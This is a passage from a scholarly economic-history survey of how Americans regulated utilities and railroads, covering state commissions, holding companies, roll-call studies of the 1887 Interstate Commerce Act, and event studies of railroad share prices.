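| Rates | Commission could set a maximum price after a complaint or its own inquiry | Charges could not exceed those of April 1, 1907, without permission, and the commission could replace unreasonable ones |
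| Entry | New franchises needed a commission's approval | A second company needed a finding of public necessity |
| City ownership | A city needed a certificate to sell power to the public | A city could buy a company at the value the commission set |

Valuation determined the amount on which customers had to pay a return. Under Wisconsin's approach, La Crosse's customers would owe a return on property worth about $700,000 rather than on $1,732,000 of claims. Companies could still argue for a higher valuation. Some told the commission that the "going value" of an established business should add anything from 5 to 100 percent to the value of the physical plant, according to a paper by Balthasar Meyer, a Wisconsin commissioner, in *The Regulation of Municipal Utilities* (King, 1912). At a 6 percent return, a 50 percent addition to a $1 million plant would cost customers an extra $30,000 a year.

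New York tackled the same problem when companies issued securities. A company could sell long-term stocks or bonds only for purposes such as buying property or building plant, and it needed the commission's approval. Companies could appeal, and in *People ex rel. Binghamton Light, Heat & Power Co. v. Stevens* a court reversed an order that had upheld the commission.

Wisconsin made its bargain with existing companies voluntary because legislators worried that imposing it would violate the companies' property rights. A company could exchange its old franchise for an indeterminate permit, which had no expiry date. The permit protected the company from a new competitor unless the commission found that the public needed one. In return, the company accepted regulation and agreed to sell to the city, if the city wanted to buy, at a price set by the commission. Ranney reports that almost all the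 companies took the permit. In 1910 the commission described it as a "legally protected monopoly" that was worth more than an ordinary franchise.

Insull's program already included exclusive territory, a secure return and protection when a franchise ended. Wisconsin's compulsory valuation came from Commons, who called it the main lesson of the federation's inquiry, although the federation gave it little emphasis. The mandatory accounts and the limits on rate increases also suited the reformers' aims better than the companies'. New York's control of securities targeted the inflated stock issues that Hughes's 1905 inquiry had exposed. The right of cities to buy private companies was a real concession to supporters of public ownership. Together, these provisions resemble the long-term contract described earlier more than a law the industry wrote for itself.

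### Did commissions forestall public ownership?

There is good evidence that executives backed commissions partly to stop cities from taking over their business. Insull attacked municipal ownership before he proposed regulation, and Easley raised money on the promise of preventing it. Ranney concludes that Wisconsin executives supported state regulation because they feared worse from the cities. The first New York rulings prohibited direct competition and stopped a municipal plant from expanding beyond its city. Wisconsin's commission blocked new municipal systems in cities that already had private service. It also gave rate increases to 50 of the 52 private companies that applied, although depressed prices or rising costs might explain some of those decisions.

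The size of the threat from public ownership is less clear. City plants' sales had doubled in five years, but most of the plants served towns too small to interest a large company, and some existed because private companies had refused to serve the town. The threat also does not explain why Insull's allies wanted rules against factories that sold their surplus power.

Histories by an admirer and by critics of Insull agree that he mattered. McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, admires him as a realist who fought hard and effectively for regulation. McDonald used memoirs that Insull dictated in 1934, the year of his fraud trial, when he had every reason to stress his public service. But McDonald also used the trade association's records from the time. McGuire and Granovetter, who are hostile to Insull, agree that the federation's recommendations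 matched his plan. This agreement is strong evidence of what Insull wanted but weaker evidence of why legislators acted.

Reformers had their own reasons to choose a regulated monopoly. King's book, published for the National Municipal League, an association of city reformers, argued that competition among utilities always collapsed and that "no amount of legislation can make it persist." Unions also stood to gain, because regulators would let companies pass wages on to customers, while city officials had reason to keep wages low. The evidence suggests that many executives supported commissions to avoid public ownership, that reformers supported them to control private companies, and that the laws gave each side part of what it wanted. Wisconsin's right of purchase would be hard to explain if the commissions had been only a device to protect private companies.

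### Holding companies and the law of 1935

The new commissions varied in strength. In King's book Joseph Eastman, a Massachusetts reformer, complained that his state's gas and electric board acted on prices and service only after a complaint, had no experts beyond its meter inspectors, and often had to trust unchecked company figures. McGuire and Granovetter cite a report that by 1915 every regulated utility was earning the maximum return its commission allowed. That is weak evidence of capture, because a commission that sets rates to yield a given return should expect companies to earn it. Their more serious point is that states wanted capital for their utilities, so each had a reason to offer investors better returns than its neighbors did.

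No state could easily control a holding company, a parent firm that owned the voting shares of electric companies in many states. Insull built one of the largest, Middle West Utilities. Holding companies sold management and engineering services to their own subsidiaries, which passed the fees on to customers in their rates. A state commission could examine the local company's books but often not the parent's. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case between Rhode Island and a Massachusetts company, that a state could not regulate the wholesale price of electricity sold across its border.

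Holding companies also depended heavily on borrowed money. Suppose an electric company with $100 million of property earns 6 percent, or $6 million. It pays 5 percent, or $4 million, on $80 million of bonds and preferred stock, which leaves $2 million for the owners of $20 million of common stock. A holding company buys half of that common stock for $10 million, borrowing $5 million at 6 percent and raising the other $5 million from its own shareholders. It receives $1 million a year, pays $300,000 in interest and earns 14 percent on its shareholders' money. Anyone who owns half of the holding company's shares, worth $2.5 million, controls a $100 million business. But if the electric company's earnings fall by a quarter, the holding company receives only $250,000 and cannot pay its interest, even though the electric company is still profitable.

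In 1928 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Its inquiry ran until 1935 and documented inflated asset values, excessive service fees and layers of companies stacked on top of one another. It also exposed the trade association's publicity campaign, which had paid professors and pressed for changes to school textbooks, often to discredit public ownership. The campaign is good evidence that the industry was still fighting public ownership thirty years after 1898.

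Insull's group collapsed in 1932, during the Depression, and hundreds of thousands of investors lost money. His main Chicago companies survived, as the electric company does in the example. Insull left for Greece, returned under arrest in 1934 and was acquitted of fraud that year. By then Insull, who had himself asked for regulation, was the best-known example used to argue for more of it.

Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The strongest version of the bill would have dissolved holding companies that could not justify their existence, a clause opponents called the "death sentence." The industry fought it with advertising and a flood of telegrams to Congress, and a Senate investigation found that many of the telegrams carried the names of people who had never agreed to send them. The House rejected that version, and the compromise that passed required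 holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new federal regulator of financial markets, and generally limited each to one connected system of utilities. The act also gave the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate wholesale electricity prices, which closed the gap the Supreme Court had opened in 1927.

Many of the largest holding companies refused to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) until the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1938. Over the following years the SEC broke up most of the big systems. This restructured the industry and was a clear defeat for the firms that then dominated it. But local electric companies kept their territories and their commission-set rates, the two parts of the bargain that Insull had proposed in 1898.

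## How the House voted on railroad regulation

Letters and draft bills show what a few railroad executives and leading politicians wanted in the 1880s, while recorded votes, or roll calls, show where hundreds of members of Congress stood. Researchers who study the roll calls on the Interstate Commerce Act disagree about whether a member's vote is better predicted by the economic interests of the member's district or by the member's general outlook, measured from votes on all kinds of subjects. If district interests are the better predictor, the votes can help show which economic groups won, but if outlook is, the law was more likely part of a wider political conflict.

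### Three groups and two votes

*Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) begins with what three groups should have wanted. Railroads wanted high rates on both short and long hauls, so they opposed the ban on pooling and the short-haul rule, and preferred a commission to fixed rules enforced by courts. Short-haul and long-haul shippers both wanted to ban pooling and do without a commission, but they disagreed about the short-haul rule, which in the earlier example could lower the farmer's rate or raise the merchant's.

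They tested these assumptions on two House votes. On July 30, 1886, the House chose John Reagan's strict bill over Shelby Cullom's milder Senate bill by 134 to 104. On January 21, 1887, it passed the compromise that became law by 219 to 41. To represent the three groups, they used each state's railroad capital, return on railroad investment and farmland value. They also recorded whether a district was a rail center, whether it lay north and west of Chicago, and which party held it.

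The results for the July vote mostly fit the assumptions. Members were less likely to back Reagan if they came from states with more railroad capital or more profitable railroads, or from beyond Chicago, where shippers relied on cheap long hauls. Members from states with valuable farmland were more likely to back him.

Gilligan and colleagues explained the final law by how Congress works. A committee can block a proposal, so a group with allies on the right committee can hold out for concessions. A bill must also pass both chambers, and a group that is weak in one may be strong in the other. The researchers concluded that the act gave some benefits to railroads and some to other interests, notably short-haul shippers. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, a study of share prices, they also described the capture and public-interest explanations as complementary.

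In *A Party System Perspective on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, the political scientist Scott James (1992) doubted the claim about committees. If railroads dominated the Senate committee, he asked, why did its bill not legalize pooling, the clause they wanted most? The House Commerce Committee was inconsistent too, backing a short-haul rule in 1886 after leaving it out of its bill in the previous Congress.

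### Measuring a member's outlook

Poole and Rosenthal's *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993) examines all forty House roll calls on railroad regulation between 1878 and 1887 and compares the economic variables with a measure of each member's outlook.

A simplified version of their method places members along a single line, say in the order A, B, C, D, E. If A, B and C vote yes and D and E vote no, a divider between C and D separates the two sides perfectly. If A, B and D vote yes and C and E vote no, even the best divider leaves one member on the wrong side. A computer finds the best divider for every vote, then moves each member to the position that produces the fewest errors, and repeats both steps until no move reduces the errors.

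Their full method places members on a flat map instead of a line. Each vote has one point for yes and one for no, and the model predicts that members will choose the nearer point. A straight line halfway between the two points therefore divides the predicted yes votes from the predicted no votes. Members close to the line are the hardest to predict.

A member's place on the map's main dimension, which runs from left to right, almost exactly matches how often the member sided with the Democrats of the former Confederacy on matters other than railroads (a correlation of 0.98). Poole and Rosenthal interpret this dimension as hostility or friendliness to large corporations. The other dimension separates farming districts from cities, mainly in the North.

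Few of the votes behind a member's left-right score concerned railroads, which limits the circularity of using the score to predict railroad votes. A member who served three terms had about 900 chances to vote. As a check, the two researchers rebuilt the scores from 161 votes taken earlier in the same Congress, only four of them on railroads. The original and rebuilt scores each correctly predicted 87 percent of the votes between Reagan's bill and Cullom's.

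The table shows the percentage of members whose votes each approach predicted correctly. On July 27, Frank Hiscock, a Republican leader from New York, moved to replace Reagan's text with the Senate bill. James explains that Hiscock wanted to force supporters of Reagan's bill to vote no, which voters at home might mistake for opposition to any regulation. The motion failed 102 to 126.

| House vote | Assuming everyone joined the majority | Economic variables | General outlook | Both |
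|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiscock's motion, July 27, 1886 | 55 | 73 | 94 | 94 |
| Reagan's bill against Cullom's, July 30, 1886 | 56 | 81 | 92 | 96 |
| Motion to take up the compromise, January 17, 1887 | 55 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Final passage, January 21, 1887 | 83 | 82 | 84 | 84 |

On the three close votes, outlook predicted how members voted much better than the economic variables did, and adding those variables to outlook improved the predictions little. The final vote is nearly useless for comparing the two, since neither predicted it much better than assuming that everyone voted yes.

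The economic variables also looked less important once the model included outlook. In a simpler statistical test of the July 30 vote, the estimated effects of railroad capital, railroad profits and farmland each fell by about 70 percent, and the effect of being beyond Chicago fell by more than 80 percent. Railroad capital and profits still had detectable effects, so district interests still mattered in the model.

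### The South and the parties

The July 30 vote divided the House by both region and party. The table leaves out third-party members and lists votes for Reagan's bill first.

| Region | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Former Confederacy and border states | 69–2 | 2–3 |
| Midwest and plains | 40–1 | 11–27 |
| New England, Middle Atlantic and Far West | 10–14 | 1–56 |

Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill. Without their votes, Cullom's bill would have won by 100 to 77. Earlier historians concentrated on the lines between Chicago and New York, as did nearly all the House debate. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that speakers ignored southern routes because they did not need to persuade the South.

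It is not certain why the South was so united, but there are two clues. Gabriel Kolko considered the region's railroad pool the only successful one in the decade before the act. Northern investors had also taken control of many southern lines, so lower rates would have moved money from northern owners to southern customers.

Party matters because it can change when a district's economy does not. In the 1884 elections, Republicans won 43 House seats from Democrats and lost 18 to them. The districts that switched parties had much the same farms and railroads afterwards, but their votes on Reagan's bill had probably changed. James also found a party divide between similar districts. Among Midwestern districts in the top third for farm output, Democrats opposed Hiscock's motion by a margin of 57 percentage points, while Republicans supported it by 56.

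The previous Congress provides a better test of the economic theory, because the House voted separately on parts of an earlier Reagan bill. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, point out that under this theory long-haul shippers should have sided with the railroads against the short-haul rule, then opposed them on creating a commission. The House divided almost the same way both times. On January 7, 1885, Democrats voted 112 to 24 to keep the short-haul rule, and Republicans voted 62 to 14 to remove it. The next day Democrats opposed a commission by 112 to 23, and Republicans supported one by 70 to 10.

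An amendment on race came closer to breaking this coalition than any of the economic ones. In December 1884 James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, moved to ban racial discrimination in passenger service. The amendment passed 134 to 97. Most northern Democrats who voted supported it, while southern Democrats opposed it 65 to 2. Reagan feared losing the South and quickly got the House to adjourn. The next day most northern Democrats helped pass a "separate but equal" amendment instead, 132 to 124. Some of them may have supported equal treatment but wanted the railroad bill more, so their votes on the second amendment are poor evidence of their views on race.

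### Whether outlook is separate from interest

Despite these results, members may have been following their districts' economic interests. An outlook score is a summary of past votes, so it is better at predicting a member's next vote than at explaining it. If poor farming districts wanted cheap freight, more silver money and lower interest rates, their representatives would have voted together on all three, and those economic interests would have shown up in the score as outlook.

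Some members saw the connection at the time. In 1884 Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, complained that the House had resisted the return to gold-backed money, forced through a silver bill and was now imposing "reactionary measures upon the commerce of the country." Poole and Rosenthal accept that economic interests helped form these alliances, and add that many northern districts contained shippers with conflicting needs, which left a member free to trade a railroad vote for support on another issue.

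The economic variables might also have predicted votes better with better data, since state averages cannot distinguish a grain town from a port in the same state. Poole and Rosenthal reply that if researchers always blame poor measurement, nobody can ever disprove the theory. They report similar results for votes on minimum wages and strip mining, which makes it less likely that weak railroad data alone explain the result. Those votes do not show how much more accurate the railroad predictions would have been with district figures.

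### Did the *Wabash* ruling produce the law?

The House and Senate failed to agree on a bill in 1885. In October 1886 the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision barred states from regulating interstate railroad shipments, and three months later Congress passed the act. Gilligan and colleagues argue that the decision helped break the deadlock. Without a federal law, people who had relied on state laws would have had almost no regulation of long-distance freight, so they had more reason to accept a compromise.

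The two votes they analyzed came before and after the court's October decision, but Poole and Rosenthal object that members faced a different choice each time. In July the House chose between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, and in January between the compromise and no law. A change in voting could therefore reflect either the court's decision or the different choice. Separating the two would require votes on the same two options before and after the decision, and no such pair exists.

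Poole and Rosenthal also argue from the debates that Congress was going to pass some law anyway, as Kolko had concluded before them. The Senate had approved Cullom's bill by 47 to 4 in May, and the House had passed Reagan's by 192 to 41 in July. But the two chambers had each passed a bill by large majorities in early 1885 without agreeing on a final text. That failure keeps the *Wabash* explanation plausible, although the Senate had acted only a month before that Congress ended, so the chambers may have run out of time. Poole and Rosenthal concede that neither study's votes can settle the question.

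### What the votes imply about railroad influence

Both studies treat the act as a compromise between the House and Senate, and Poole and Rosenthal call the economic theory behind the earlier study convincing, even though the votes gave it little support. Gilligan and colleagues argue that the railroads were one of several organized interests and won concessions because Congress gave their allies power to block a bill. Poole and Rosenthal instead emphasize a lasting House majority hostile to big corporations, opposed by a pro-railroad minority based in the Northeast, which makes it hard to believe that the railroads controlled the House.

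The final vote also counts against the idea that railroads wanted the act. Gilligan and colleagues expected members from districts with strong railroad interests to favor the compromise, but in their data, members from states with more railroad capital and higher railroad profits were less likely to vote for it. This is weak evidence about the railroads themselves, because the capital and profit figures cover whole states and only 41 members voted no.

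The Senate was more favorable to the railroads. Republicans had only eight more seats than Democrats, and senators usually followed their party on the short-haul rule. On May 12, 1886, the Senate rejected George Edmunds's mild wording of the rule 23 to 24, then adopted Johnson Camden's stricter version 26 to 24. Edmunds immediately tried again and won 27 to 24, mainly because a few previously absent Republicans had arrived. Poole and Rosenthal judge that the later compromise with the House favored the Senate.

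Absences limit what researchers can learn from the House too. Of its 325 members, 87 did not vote when the House chose between Reagan's bill and Cullom's. Members near the model's dividing line were the most likely to miss railroad votes. Poole and Rosenthal suspect that some absences were part of a trade, because it may be easier to persuade two opponents to stay away than to win one of them over. Roll calls do not record why members were absent, so researchers cannot tell from them which absences were traded.

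The votes also cannot show how the text came about. Reagan and Cullom settled the main terms while reconciling their bills, and the House then voted once on the whole result. A member who liked the short-haul rule but disliked the commission had to accept both or reject both. The House took no separate recorded vote on the "similar circumstances" loophole in the short-haul rule, so any evidence that a railroad lobbied to keep it would be in letters or committee papers.

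## Freight rates and share prices around the 1887 act

Researchers have studied the effects of the 1887 act by comparing railroad rates before and after it, and by examining railroad share prices as the law took shape. Most accept that short-haul rates fell. They disagree about whether the act raised long-haul rates and whether the railroads benefited overall.

### How one rule can help or hurt the same railroad

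Suppose a railroad has no competitor in a farm town but several on its route between two large cities. Carrying a ton costs it $10 on either route. The town would ship 50 tons if carriage were free, and ships one ton less for each dollar the railroad charges per ton. The railroad therefore earns most there by charging $30 a ton, at which it carries 20 tons and makes $400. Competition holds the rate between the cities to $15 a ton, at which the railroad carries 60 tons and makes $300. It must pay for its track out of the combined $700.

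The short-haul rule forbids the railroad to charge the town more than the cities. If it cuts the local rate to $15, the town ships 35 tons, local profit drops to $175 and total profit falls to $475. If long-haul rates instead rise to $25 and the railroad's long-haul freight shrinks to 45 tons, it can charge the town $25, carry 25 tons and make $375 there, plus $675 on the long route. Total profit then rises to $1,050.

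Shippers' gains and losses can also be measured in dollars. When the local rate falls from $30 to $15 a ton, shippers save $15 on each of the 20 tons already moving and gain an average of $7.50, after paying the rate, on each of the 15 new tons.

| | Before the rule | Local rate falls to $15 | Long-haul rate rises to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rate | $30 | $15 | $25 |
| Long-haul rate | $15 | $15 | $25 |
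| Railroad's profit | $700 | $475 | $1,050 |
| Change for the railroad | | −$225 | +$350 |
| Change for the town's shippers | | +$412.50 | +$112.50 |
| Change for long-haul shippers | | $0 | −$525 |

The town gains in both cases, but much less when the long-haul rate is the one that changes. With these figures, the railroad is as well off as before the law if the two rates meet at $18, and better off if they meet at any higher rate up to $45.

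### Why the result depends on competition for long hauls

A railroad cannot raise its long-haul rate alone, because merchants in the cities would switch to a rival. In a 1987 working paper, Gilligan and colleagues explained why the rivals might raise their rates too. In their model, several railroads compete on one long route, and each is the only railroad on a short route. Without the rule, a railroad can cut its rate between the cities and keep charging the town $30. With the rule, any cut between the cities forces a cut in the town. For example, cutting the long-haul rate from $25 to $15 would also lose a railroad $200 of local profit. Every railroad therefore has less reason to compete for long hauls, even without an agreement.

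The strength of this effect depends on how the railroads compete, which the model describes with a number, θ. It is 0 if they undercut one another until the rate equals the cost of carrying another ton, and 1 if they act together as a single monopolist. If each railroad assumes that its rivals will keep carrying the same tonnage whatever it does, θ equals its share of the market. Without the rule, the long-haul rate p then satisfies

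p × (1 + θ/e) = c

where c is the cost of another ton and e is the percentage change in tonnage when the rate rises by 1 percent, a negative number. In the example e is −0.375 at a rate of $15. Eight equal railroads would each have θ = 1/8, and 15 × (1 − 0.125/0.375) = 10, which is the cost. The $15 rate is therefore what eight equal railroads would charge.

The next table applies the short-haul rule to different numbers of railroads, keeping the traffic available to each one the same and assuming that the law does not change how they compete.

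| Railroads on the long route | Long-haul rate before | Rate on both routes after | Each railroad's profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $26.54 | $1,075 | $1,094 |
| 4 | $19.00 | $21.32 | $886 | $896 |
| 8 | $15.00 | $16.94 | $700 | $625 |
| Any number, in an all-out rate war | $10.00 | $10.00 | $400 | $0 |

With few competitors, each railroad earns slightly more under the rule, because the gain from the higher long-haul rate outweighs the loss in the town. With eight competitors, each earns less. In an all-out rate war, the rule does not change the long-haul rate, and a railroad would do better to abandon the long route and keep its $400 from the town.

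Gilligan and colleagues add that railroads are more likely to gain when long-haul shippers respond strongly to the rate and local shippers do not. They think this was probably true in the 1880s, because merchants in the big terminals could use barges or store their goods until rates fell.

The rule alone does not raise a $15 rate to $25 in any of these cases. A rise that large would require the railroads to compete less fiercely, and some historians say the act had that effect.

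### What happened to freight rates

In *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), the economist Paul MacAvoy argued that the act strengthened railroad cartels. He studied the lines that carried grain east from Chicago between 1870 and 1900 and measured how often cartel members cheated on the agreed rates. MacAvoy and others who held this view noted that long-haul rates were higher and steadier after 1887, and concluded that the new commission was keeping rates up and stable, which the pools had failed to do.

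Before the act, the cartel on these routes was the Joint Executive Committee, which operated openly and legally. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether shifts in costs and demand alone could explain the movements in rates and tonnage. They could not, and Porter concluded that the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars.

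Economists have two main theories of what sets off such wars. In the first, members cannot see one another's secret discounts, so they take an unexpected drop in business as a sign of cheating and retaliate. In the second, wars break out in good times, when a railroad that undercuts the others has the most freight to win. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested both on the committee's records and found some support for the first. This helps MacAvoy's case, since published rates made discounts harder to hide.

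The economist Thomas Ulen, who had studied how railroad cartels policed themselves before 1887, was not persuaded that the act had raised rates. He argued that rates could have risen afterwards because demand for rail transport was strong and steady, which makes any private agreement easier to keep. Later work on the committee gives this objection some support. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used current and future grain prices in Chicago and New York to estimate what shippers expected to pay for transport, and traced the cartel's instability to surprises in the grain market. If they are right, a few calm years in the grain trade would have raised the average rate even without the act.

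General price movements cause a similar problem. A railroad that keeps its rate at 20 cents while wages and coal prices fall by 5 percent gains about as much as it would by raising its rate 5 percent while other prices hold steady. Someone comparing rates before and after 1887 can therefore mistake a change in the whole economy for an effect of the law.

Blonigen and Cristea (2013), in *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs*, estimated the act's effect by comparing American cities with European ones, which the act did not cover. They used the difference in wheat prices between two cities as a measure of the cost of moving wheat between them. If that difference shrank by three cents a bushel for both a pair of American cities and a pair of European ones, their method would attribute none of the change to the act. They found that the act had no effect on the level of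 American transport costs but made them much less volatile.

Blonigen and Cristea conclude that the act helped to stabilize cartel prices after a period of rate wars. But they found that rates became steadier while the average stayed the same, which does not fit that reading perfectly. A route that charged $25 for nine months and $15 during a three-month rate war would average $22.50 over the year. If the law had only ended the war, the average would have risen to $25. The unchanged average suggests that rates in peaceful months also fell, which would have benefited shippers.

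The evidence on short hauls is less contested, and even writers who think the act served the railroads accept that short-haul rates fell. The commission said in its 1897 annual report that it had eliminated flagrant cases of local discrimination except in parts of the Southeast, though it had an interest in saying so. In Kanazawa and Noll's summary of the research, the act gave some relief to towns with one railroad and helped the cartels on routes between the main hubs. Peltzman's theory predicts this pattern.

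Economists have disagreed about whether shippers and railroads gained more than they lost from the early regulation. In 1970 Robert Spann and Edward Erickson calculated that it had done net harm. Zerbe (1980), in *The Costs and Benefits of Early Regulation of the Railroads*, replied that they had left out part of the gains and misapplied their own estimates of how shippers responded to rates. Using the same data and a range of assumptions, Zerbe found a net benefit in 70 percent of the calculations. In the calculation that used Spann and Erickson's central assumptions, both railroads and shippers as a whole gained.

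The invented railroad shows how this can happen. If its two rates meet at $19, its profit rises by $65. The town's shippers gain $280.50 and long-haul shippers lose $228, so shippers as a group are $52.50 better off. If the rates meet at $25, shippers' losses exceed their gains by $62.50. A small difference in the estimated rise in long-haul rates can change whether shippers gain or lose overall. Zerbe's 70 percent is therefore a reason to doubt that the act did net harm in its early years, but it doesn't prove that the act did good. Zerbe also left open how the country could have had these early gains without the commission's long-run costs.

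In *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900*, Priest (2016) compared the grain traffic MacAvoy studied with shipments of refined oil from Pittsburgh and Cleveland to the East Coast. Many competing merchants shipped grain, while Standard Oil dominated oil shipments and could bargain as a single powerful customer. Priest found it unclear whether the grain cartels or Standard Oil's dominance was better for the public.

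### How an event study works

Freight rates alone are not enough to tell whether the railroads gained, because a railroad may earn more from a lower rate if it carries enough extra freight. Economists have therefore studied share prices. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price should move as soon as investors expect a law to change those profits. An event study measures that movement around the dates when investors received news of the law.

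Suppose investors learn that the short-haul rule will permanently add $350 a year to the railroad's profit. If they want a 5 percent return, the company is worth $7,000 more, and the total value of its shares should rise by that amount at once instead of over decades.

The researcher then has to separate the effect of the news from other causes of share price changes. In the 1880s, shares in the railroads between Chicago and the East rose or fell by about 1.7 percent for every 1 percent change in industrial shares. If industrial shares rose 3 percent in a month, these railroads' shares should have risen about 5 percent without any news about regulation. If they rose 8 percent, the researcher attributes the other 3 percentage points to the news. These shares often rose or fell by several percent for no identifiable reason, so the researcher must also check whether a 3-point difference is larger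 than chance would likely produce.

### The gains of 1886 and 1887

Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. They sorted railroads into five groups of four to seven companies and added a group of coal-mining companies to represent short-haul shippers. The first period they chose was October and November 1886, when investors learned of the *Wabash* decision, which in their view made a federal law much more likely. The second was April and May 1887, when the new commission began work and started to deal with the short-haul rule.

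The table gives the extra monthly return in each period, with standard errors in brackets, after adjusting for industrial share prices, bank activity, pig iron output and the general price level. As a rule of thumb, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Group | October–November 1886 | April–May 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1% (4.7) | 6.7% (4.8) |
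| Chicago to the East Coast | 3.3% (3.1) | 7.7% (3.1) |
| Iowa pool | 0.2% (2.6) | 2.1% (2.6) |
| Southern railroads | 10.0% (3.1) | 0.1% (3.1) |
| Western railroads | 1.2% (2.5) | 3.4% (2.6) |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 1.5% (2.9) | 2.6% (2.9) |

Every estimate is positive, and Gilligan and colleagues concluded that the act benefited both short-haul shippers and railroads. They put the railroads' gain at $461 million, using what they call a crude calculation. But only two of the ten railroad estimates are more than twice their standard errors. The results are good evidence that investors did not expect the act to ruin the railroads, but weaker evidence that all types of railroads gained.

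The coal companies are an imperfect stand-in for farmers and country merchants. By 1905 railroads owned or controlled many coal companies. If they already owned or controlled some in 1886, part of the gain in coal shares may have reflected gains to the railroads.

The 1886 result also has another possible explanation. The *Wabash* decision made a federal law more likely, but it also freed railroads from state rules, which could have raised their shares even if investors had expected nothing from Congress. The coal shares count against this explanation, because coal companies were shippers and should have lost from the end of state regulation, yet their shares rose.

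Gilligan and colleagues then tested their explanation against the cartel theory. If the act helped by holding cartels together, railroads with a history of rate wars should have gained most. They found no sign of this. The biggest gain in 1886 went to southern railroads, which had the most successful cartel and so needed the least help. Gains were larger where railroads earned more on their capital, which the researchers took as a sign of local monopoly. They were smaller where farmland was valuable and farmers had more influence over state regulators.

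This test is weaker than it looks because it uses three characteristics to explain differences among only five groups of railroads. Its measure of return also divides total revenue, rather than profit, by capital, so a busy railroad with high expenses could score as highly as a profitable monopoly.

In 1990 Gilligan and colleagues published a revised version with a different result for 1887. Railroad shares still rose as the act approached, consistent with their model. But the commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule took away some of those gains, and the pattern of losses did not fit the idea that the rule was an important part of early regulation. They still believed the act served several interests at once, but the revision weakens their explanation that it did so through the short-haul rule.

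### The 1890s as a second test

*Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager 1989) found that the act raised railroad share prices significantly. Railroad shares then fell when court decisions in the 1890s took away much of the commission's power. If the commission had been a burden on the railroads, their shares should have risen. Prager concluded that the railroads had welcomed regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements.

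The logic of a cartel can explain why the railroads fought for those court victories even if the commission was useful to them. Each railroad wanted to escape a particular order but also wanted the commission to keep its rivals to their published rates, so a win for one railroad could leave all of them worse off.

However, the Supreme Court also ruled against the western railroads' rate agreement in 1897. That ruling threatened cartels directly, so a fall in share prices that year could reflect it as well as the commission's losses in court.

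Prager agrees with Gilligan and colleagues that investors expected the act to help railroads. They disagree about why, and a rise in the average railroad's share price fits both explanations. In the invented example, the railroad's profit rises to $1,050 whether a cartel or the short-haul rule pushed the long-haul rate to $25. Only comparisons between railroads can distinguish the two explanations, and there are few groups to compare.

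### News that arrived slowly

Event studies work best when the news is a surprise. If investors already thought the law was 80 percent likely to pass, $5,600 of the $7,000 gain in the earlier example would be in the share price before the final vote, and the vote would add only $1,400. A researcher who looked only at the day of the vote would conclude that the law did little for the railroad.

Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that tests on monthly or daily share prices had little power to detect their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the formal announcements. Joskow and Rose (1987), in their survey *The Effects of Economic Regulation*, warn that votes in Congress are especially easy to anticipate and suggest that regulators' decisions are better events to test.

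There is no obvious date from which to measure the 1887 act's effect on share prices. Poole and Rosenthal think some federal law was already on its way before the *Wabash* decision. If so, share prices already reflected much of the expected effect by October 1886. Gilligan and colleagues note that the *New York Times* reported by December 10 that the bill would almost certainly pass. But December falls outside their two-month period, so their estimate excludes any rise in share prices as the compromise took shape that month.

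The spring of 1887 is no clearer, because the commission issued its Louisville and Nashville ruling on June 15, after the second period had ended. In April and May, investors were still guessing how strictly it would apply the short-haul rule. Gilligan and colleagues say that adding months to either period does not change their general results, though it makes the estimates less precise.

Joskow and Rose also stress that the effect of regulation can only be defined relative to a stated alternative. Because the alternative in 1887 was not a free market, investors may have compared the new law with the rate wars of the mid-1880s, another round of state laws, or Reagan's harsher bill. Share prices could have risen after a mild law because investors were relieved to avoid a severe one.

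Share prices also reflect only what investors believed at the time. In 1887 nobody could know that the courts would weaken the commission, or that Congress would later give it control over rates. *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (Mullin, 2000) applied the same method to the years from 1910 to 1917, when the commission refused rate increases and, according to Albro Martin, deprived the railroads of capital. Several of the commission's decisions caused significant losses for railroad shareholders. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, their shares rose sharply, which suggests that investors preferred federal control to regulation by the commission.

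## Comparisons between states with and without utility commissions

The Interstate Commerce Act applied to the whole country at once, so nobody could compare railroads under the act with similar American railroads outside it. States began regulating electric companies at different times, which has let economists study which states created commissions first and what then happened to prices, profits and investment. They still disagree about whether the commissions served the companies at customers' expense or protected investments that customers needed.

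### How the comparison works and why it can mislead

Massachusetts gave its gas board power over electricity in 1887. New York set up a gas and electricity commission in 1905, two years before its broader utility law. According to the dates in *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley 1996), eighteen states had commissions with power over electric companies by the end of 1912, and nine more acted in 1913. The total reached forty in 1934. Texas, Iowa and Florida were among the eight states that waited longest. The Census Bureau collected figures on electric companies every five years from 1902 to 1937, so researchers can follow most states before and after they gained such commissions.

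Suppose state A creates a commission in 1913, and state B has none until the 1920s.

| | Price per kilowatt-hour in 1912 | Price in 1917 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, with a commission from 1913 | 4.0 cents | 3.6 cents | −10% |
| State B, without a commission | 5.0 cents | 4.0 cents | −20% |

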